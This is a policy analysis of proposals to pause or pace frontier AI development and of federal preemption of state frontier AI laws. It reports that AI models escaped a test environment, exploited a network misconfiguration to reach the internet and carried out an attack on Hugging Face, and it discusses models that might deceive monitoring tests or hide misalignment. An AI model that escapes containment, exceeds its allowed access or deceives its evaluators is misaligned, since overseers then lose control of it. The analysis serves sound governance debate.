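In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to "pace" development, meaning to slow it deliberately. In September, Amodei (2026) backed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators placed in every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included China.

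Most of the newer proposals are about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a more capable AI, which then helps build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but might increase the risk of losing control of AI.

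The proposals differ in what they would stop:

- A ban: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.
- A waiting period: Amodei suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
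- Capability thresholds: OpenAI would make developers show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.
- A conditional slowdown: Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would have the government define danger thresholds for automated AI research now. If research crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI.
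- Research protocols: MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI experiments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

### When the danger starts in the laboratory

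An unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring a licence to release models, or a safety test just before release, would not have prevented the attack. A rule that does not reduce the risk fails the suitability step of the EU test, even if it imposes little burden. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) therefore calls for safeguards for risky uses of models "behind closed doors" as well as for public releases. CFG, a European think tank, likewise argues that testing before deployment is not enough and that states should act before developers build potentially dangerous systems.

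This argument justifies some rule on development, but not necessarily a slowdown. Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers could now use the time well. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

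His reasoning also implies that a pause should last only while the research it makes room for is producing results. If researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of 2023, they may eventually learn all they can from the models of 2026. A long halt would then stop them from studying the behaviour that matters most.

### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay over time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety research is exempt and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

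The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows fast development much more than slow development. The table shows, for invented building times, how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it needed each model to build the next.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
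| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however good its AI became at research. The 14-day wait would allow up to 26, so it would do little to slow the runaway process that worries Amodei. At the slower pace, though, even the 90-day wait would reduce output by more than one generation a year. A legislature worried only about a sudden acceleration could apply the wait only when development exceeds a set speed.

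A company might get round a limit on new frontier models by making many small updates, none of which counts as a new model. The data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) raises a related problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asking whether a pause on self-improvement would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems. A broad definition would therefore stop ordinary engineering, while a definition limited to development without human involvement would miss everything companies do now.

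Lorica's objection is strongest against a ban. A waiting period would let engineers keep using the previous model, so a somewhat overbroad definition would harm them less. Lorica, who prefers to rely on existing law, accepts short delays for safety testing. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company uses a model in its own research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to research tools and training systems.

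### Delayed benefits and rivals who carry on

A pause delays useful models along with dangerous ones. Suppose a one-year pause delays benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The pause breaks even if it lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Researchers would have to use the year to make later models safer, because postponing a catastrophe by a year does not by itself lower that probability.

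Now suppose that the total probability of catastrophe is 5%, with three points coming from developers that must obey the pause and two from developers that need not. The pause has to remove two of the three points it can reach. If it also adds one point of risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead, it has to remove all three. All these figures are invented, but they show why the argument about rivals matters so much.

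MacCarthy and Beier describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company presses ahead because it might suffer a permanent loss if it slowed down alone. A law can solve this problem among American companies by binding them all at once, but it can't bind Chinese companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei would pair a slowdown with export restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft, both meant to preserve the American lead.

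Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the Chinese threat more manageable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. If the answer is no, China is not the main reason Amodei opposes a pause, and the dispute is about whether companies can build the technology safely.

Elon Musk expects research to continue regardless. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If the danger arises inside the laboratory, that kind of slowdown would deny the public the benefits while the companies kept running the risk.

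Enforcement is difficult even within one country. Officials can find a large data centre, but they would need access to a company's records to know what its engineers were doing there. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei's plan includes no protection against the officials who would hold this power. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) also warns that lawsuits could overturn limits on AI development or research. It finds that requiring approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, so a law would need at least a clear way for developers to contest a refusal.

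### The Trump administration's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sam Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is far from an agreement to slow down.

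Trump's argument assumes that the winner of the race will control what it has built. Advocates of a slowdown doubt this, so the argument works against them only if American companies can keep control of their systems without slowing down. It is stronger against a pause that America adopts alone, because a foreign developer might soon build the same dangerous system with fewer precautions.

Trump could also veto a bill from the incoming Democratic Congress. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass bipartisan measures, such as requirements to stop model theft, but he doubts these would be enough.

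He also cites polls in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. This is good evidence that a slowdown would be popular in principle, but not that people would accept a year's delay to a medical treatment that AI might help to discover.

### What the companies' own pauses show

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training again while it strengthened its safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

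The August pause shows that a developer can interrupt major training work at short notice and survive. But the pause was brief enough that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by pausing, because pausing training can free computers for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

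Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google did not wait, and Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

A legal pause would probably cost each company less than pausing alone did in these episodes, since a law would stop its American rivals too. The public would lose more, because customers of a company that pauses alone can turn to a competitor. These episodes provide little evidence about enforcement, because a company that stops voluntarily has no reason to hide a training run from an inspector.

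Altman has discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, which might be a lighter measure than a law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions protect it only partly. Congress could add an exemption for safety agreements, which would not burden developers that stayed out, but even one such developer could put pressure on the rest to resume.

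### Do light rules lead to stronger ones?

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence support light rules in the meantime. They expect these rules to do little directly to prevent extinction, but hope they will make stronger ones possible. A government cannot enforce a pause without knowing who is training frontier models, so registration and monitoring would have to come first. Incident reports, published tests and whistleblower protection could also expose a frightening failure early enough for governments to respond.

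A more speculative hope is that passing one law makes politicians more willing to pass the next. Psychologists describe a similar foot-in-the-door effect in individuals, who become more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for the effect, and legislatures may behave differently from individuals. A weak law could also make politicians less willing to pass another, as the AI Now Institute warned about audits. Illinois added audits after California required disclosure, but this does not show that one law caused the other, because both states were responding to the same growing concern about AI.

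Light-touch advocates who fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules are therefore right about what some of its supporters want. That justifies watching the next bill closely, but not rejecting a reporting duty whose own benefits outweigh its burdens. Supporters should also defend the duty on the basis of those benefits. If its only benefit were to make a pause easier to pass, it would not by itself be a suitable way to reduce risk.

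### Would a lighter measure reach the same aim?

Stopping test agents from attacking other companies probably doesn't require a pause. Lorica calls training security the least controversial of the proposals he reviewed. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access during training, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test these defences. A law could require such precautions and monitoring for unauthorised activity while letting training continue.

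The research protocols that MacCarthy and Beier want could work in a similar way, and genetics offers a precedent. In 1975, scientists who met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms agreed to match containment to the danger of each experiment, to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and to stop some experiments, including work with toxin-producing genes. Their recommendations led to official guidelines, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Quartz writes that no major incident has been reported since, and that a biotechnology industry still emerged. The good record may be partly because the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. AI developers also face more commercial pressure than most geneticists did in 1975, and they have no equivalent of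 bacteria that cannot survive outside a laboratory.

Keeping AI development from moving faster than people can check it is a harder aim, but it can still be pursued with lighter measures than a pause. Amodei's proposals include risk assessments before training or internal use, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz doubts that these would be strong enough, because a company can write a risk report that satisfies the law without being candid, and companies have already withheld some access from evaluators to protect their secrets. A legal right of access would address the second problem with far less disruption than stopping the research.

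The case for a pause is strongest when the aim is to avoid building an AI that nobody can control. Wiblin thinks that unless development slows around the human level, companies will more likely than not build misaligned superintelligent machines that can hide their misalignment. If he is right, testing and containment are not equally effective alternatives to a pause, because a test may pass a dangerous model and a containment system may fail. But his estimate is a personal judgment, and it supports limits on the most capable future systems better than a halt to all frontier training today.

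Fist and colleagues' proposal is lighter than an immediate pause, and would be as effective if officials could recognise the threshold before a company crossed it. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they mainly recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as giving government more insight into automated research. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold, like one based on compute, could miss dangers that arise when many copies of a model work together.

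OpenAI would base the first threshold's safeguards on whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to the danger. Congress could require a developer to stop increasing a model's capabilities when independent evaluators can no longer monitor it reliably, and let the developer resume once they can. Evaluators would first need to agree on a test of monitoring, and a model that can deceive them might pass it. Advocates of a longer pause would have to show that the risk of such deception justifies stopping earlier, and say what evidence would let development resume.

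## What do the rules cost together, and would one national rule cost less?

In a single year a frontier developer may have to publish a safety framework, pay an auditor and report incidents to several governments. Each of those duties could be proportionate and the total still excessive. The total has four parts:

- Direct compliance is what a company spends on staff, lawyers, tests and auditors.
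- Delay is what the company and its customers lose while a model waits for a test or a decision.
- Deterred entry occurs when the expected burden persuades someone not to start or expand a company.
- Benefits forgone are the gains to the public from products that nobody releases as a result.

### Adding up the duties

The table adds up invented compliance costs for two firms that only just reach the FRONTIER Act's three-year spending thresholds for large and very large developers.

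| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI development spending per year | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| Safety framework and reports | $4 million | $4 million |
| Yearly compliance audit | $5 million (1.5% of spending) | $5 million (0.15%) |
| Independent verification organization | Not required | $20 million |
| Total | $9 million (2.7%) | $29 million (0.9%) |

Neither total looks ruinous, though the smaller firm pays three times the share. Delay could easily cost more. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a two-week wait would cost $200 million, less whatever customers spend later instead. The length of the delay also depends on whether the duties can overlap. A two-week test and a four-week review take four weeks if they run at the same time and six if one has to follow the other.

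Complying with several rules together usually costs less than the sum of what each would cost alone, because the same staff and documents serve several duties. The benefits can overlap as well. Suppose a risk has an expected loss of $100 million a year, and three measures each cost $15 million and remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. The first saves $20 million, the second $16 million and the third $12.8 million. Any one of the measures would pass a cost-benefit test alone, but the third fails once the other two are in force.

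Light-touch advocates therefore have a point when they object to a new duty even if it looks cheap by itself. But some measures make others more useful. A compliance audit needs a safety framework to check against, and an emergency order achieves little if nobody reports the danger. A legislature has to consider what a new duty adds to the ones already in force.

### What has anyone measured?

Direct compliance costs should be the easiest to measure, because developers have the invoices. But most of the estimates that lobbyists and officials have published are for other rules.

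A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, before the cost of verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, disputed that figure. Both estimates were based on a draft that had no duties for general-purpose models, so neither covers the rules that frontier developers now face.

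Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projected cost of more than half a billion dollars for a rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator. He also reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The survey did not measure what these businesses spend, and small businesses are exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties.

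The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, objects that opponents of regulation "don't even bother to estimate" what it costs. It calls the costs relatively modest but doesn't estimate them either. Developers could provide an estimate by publishing what they spent on SB 53 in 2026, excluding safety work they would have done anyway.

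Researchers may never be able to measure how much frontier rules deter companies from entering the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a change of one after a law passes could easily be chance. The three state laws probably cause little delay, since none makes a developer wait for approval. The benefits forgone are the largest unknown, and the best-known estimate in the debate is mostly about them.

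### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. It wants federal law to override state AI laws, an approach called preemption. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

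About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper contractors. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and cites CCIA's own research that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive. He then assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying 15% by 20% gives a 3% productivity gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

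The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, and assumes that the government collects its usual 17.3% of the extra output. The forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It covers the effect of AI as a whole, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but Wagener's table labels the larger economy as GDP with federal preemption and compares it with a baseline that lacks the 1.5%.

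The estimate therefore counts everything AI adds to the economy as a gain from preemption. That would be correct only if AI added nothing while state laws remained in force, but Wagener predicts only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". The extra revenue would be $56 billion if preemption produced a tenth of AI's gain, and $5.6 billion if it produced a hundredth.

Wagener's calculation doesn't depend on what state laws require. He counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 but doesn't use that number in the calculation. His data stop in July 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law.

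Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated savings of up to $269 billion. He later lowered the contractor figure from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised the tax figure from $204 billion to $561 billion. The tax figure rose because he used a different growth forecast and let the gains build up from year to year.

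Other estimates suggest that his forecast for AI is reasonable and that the problem is the share he assigns to preemption. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calculates that AI could reduce federal debt by roughly $435 billion by 2035. That is the effect of AI as a whole, yet it is smaller than the revenue CCIA attributes to preemption alone, although debt and revenue are different measures. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), a Yale team found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI raises growth slowly, and $216 billion more if growth is rapid. CCIA's figure for that year is $47 billion, well within that range.

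### Do three state laws make a patchwork?

The patchwork argument is that companies operating nationwide must obey many different state laws. It is strongest when the laws contradict each other. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that smaller services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

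The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois don't appear to conflict in this way. Their definitions and main duties are nearly identical, and where they differ, it is usually because one law adds a requirement, such as the yearly audit in Illinois or registration in New York. A developer could write one safety framework that covers all three laws' requirements and send much the same incident report to each state.

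A company that wants a single reporting procedure still has to follow whichever state's deadline comes first. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident occurred, and California requires one within 15 days of discovery. California's deadline can therefore come first despite its longer period, for example if a developer discovers a problem and takes three weeks to determine what it was.

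Suppose, again with invented figures, that the framework and reports cost $4 million a year for the first state, and that each further state adds $300,000 for legal work and separate forms. Complying in three states would then cost $4.6 million a year instead of $12 million, and only $600,000 of that would come from the patchwork. With twenty such laws, the patchwork would cost $5.7 million a year, or 1.7% of yearly AI spending for a developer at the $1 billion threshold.

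Audits could become much more expensive. If ten states each required a separate $5 million audit, the same developer would spend 15% of its AI budget on them. States could avoid this by accepting an audit a company had completed for another state. OpenAI suggested a similar approach in 2025, when it asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments.

If a national law preempted the three state laws, a developer that sells models in Europe would still have two sets of rules to follow, down from four, because it must comply with the AI Act whatever Congress does.

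### How the preemption proposals changed

The first major proposal would have frozen state regulation of AI for ten years. The House passed a version in 2025 that exempted criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz then introduced a nearly identical version without that exemption, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the freeze. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied his version more closely to federal broadband grants. The think tank argued that it was still a blanket ban, and that states could lose access to a $42.5 billion broadband programme as well as the $500 million Congress was adding to it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

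Supporters tried again late that year through the annual defence bill, and CCIA published its $600 billion estimate during that push. The attempt also failed, and President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds.

A president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made that point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC raised the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

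Federal pressure may weaken or stop state AI laws even without formal preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast reported that White House opposition helped stop Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan responded in June with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office described those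 laws as "federalized", but Roll Call reported that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

Opponents included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases.

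The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal duties.

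In November Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

| Proposal | What it would do to state law | Federal duties for developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze, 2025 | Block nearly all AI regulation | None | Removed by the Senate |
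| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge laws in court and withhold some funds | None | In force; no court ruling reported |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Replace state rules with a national standard | Left to Congress | Proposal only |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Block laws on AI development for three years | Disclosure, incident reports and outside verification | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
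| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Block state duties in three areas, with no end date | Disclosure, incident reports, audits and verification | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Displace only less protective laws | Broader incident reports, plus duties on recursive self-improvement | Full text not released |

### States as laboratories, or one standard?

Fiefia, a Republican, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". On the December panel he said they can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. SB 53's first year supports his view, because the break-in at Hugging Face showed how little the law's definition of an incident covers. The FRONTIER Act's definition avoids one of California's mistakes by including theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

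Comparing states to laboratories works less well for frontier AI than for, say, school policy. If California makes a developer change how it tests models, the developer will probably test them the same way for customers in Texas. Nobody can then compare a regulated state with an unregulated one, and Texans live with a rule that Californians chose. This is a good reason to prefer a decision by Congress, but it also means that the strictest state law can serve as a national standard, without a patchwork of state rules.

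Fiefia concedes much of the case for a federal role. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he said of a proposed three-year ban on state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, because Congress has not acted and he isn't confident it will pass a comprehensive law within a year.

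Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues from the history of other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Schruers also wants one standard for all fifty states, but told the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". By that reasoning, a national law as strict as the strictest state's would meet his aim. Butler wants nearly that. He would have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

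They would probably still dispute how strict the standard should be and whether states may exceed it. Floor preemption would let states exceed it, but would save companies very little, because a developer that already follows the strictest state law gains almost nothing when Congress displaces the weaker ones. A ceiling, which also blocks stricter state laws, would save more. Part of the saving would come from fewer forms and fewer lawyers, and the rest from offering less protection than some states would have required.

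Under a floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. If federal law required a report on stolen weights within 72 hours, and a state allowed 15 days but also required reports on near misses, each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could reduce litigation over such conflicts by having courts compare individual duties instead of whole laws. A developer would then report thefts on the federal schedule and near misses on the state's.

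### Is it proportionate to displace state law without a federal duty?

The three-step test doesn't bind Congress, but it is useful for judging preemption, as it is for other measures. The ten-year freeze would have reduced inconsistency between state laws, so it was suitable for that aim. It does poorly on necessity, because Congress has less drastic ways to reduce inconsistency. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, discusses several, including conditional preemption, waivers, and federal incentives for states to adopt model laws.

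The balance step depends on what the state laws achieve. Under the invented figures above, ten developers that each spend $4.6 million a year on the three state laws would save $46 million a year if Congress abolished those laws without replacing them. Only $6 million of that would come from removing differences between the states, and the rest would come from ending the duties themselves. If the laws lower the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.046 percentage points, abolishing them costs more than it saves.

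Someone who thinks the laws achieve less than that could reasonably want Congress to remove them without replacing them, since a state duty that was never worth its cost needs no replacement. But that is an argument against disclosure and audits, and its supporters have to make it openly. Slight differences between three states' forms don't show that the duties are useless.

Opponents of the 2025 freeze complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that it would replace state laws "with nothing". In January 2026, a coalition of groups made a milder proposal. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a national framework.

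Temporary preemption does less harm than permanent preemption if Congress never passes the new framework, but it also makes Congress less likely to pass it. Developers that face state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules, and they have less reason once those laws are preempted. Congress could keep that incentive by passing the duties and the preemption together, as the FRONTIER Act would.

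The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act gives large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but it does not delay the clause that preempts state laws. States might therefore lose the power to enforce their own rules months before the federal rules apply. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

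The second gap is in coverage. The preemption clause protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to those that have trained one with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring incident reports about smaller models, but California could not require them and federal law would not. Trahan's floor would presumably close this gap, because a state duty is more protective than no duty. Congress could close the first gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
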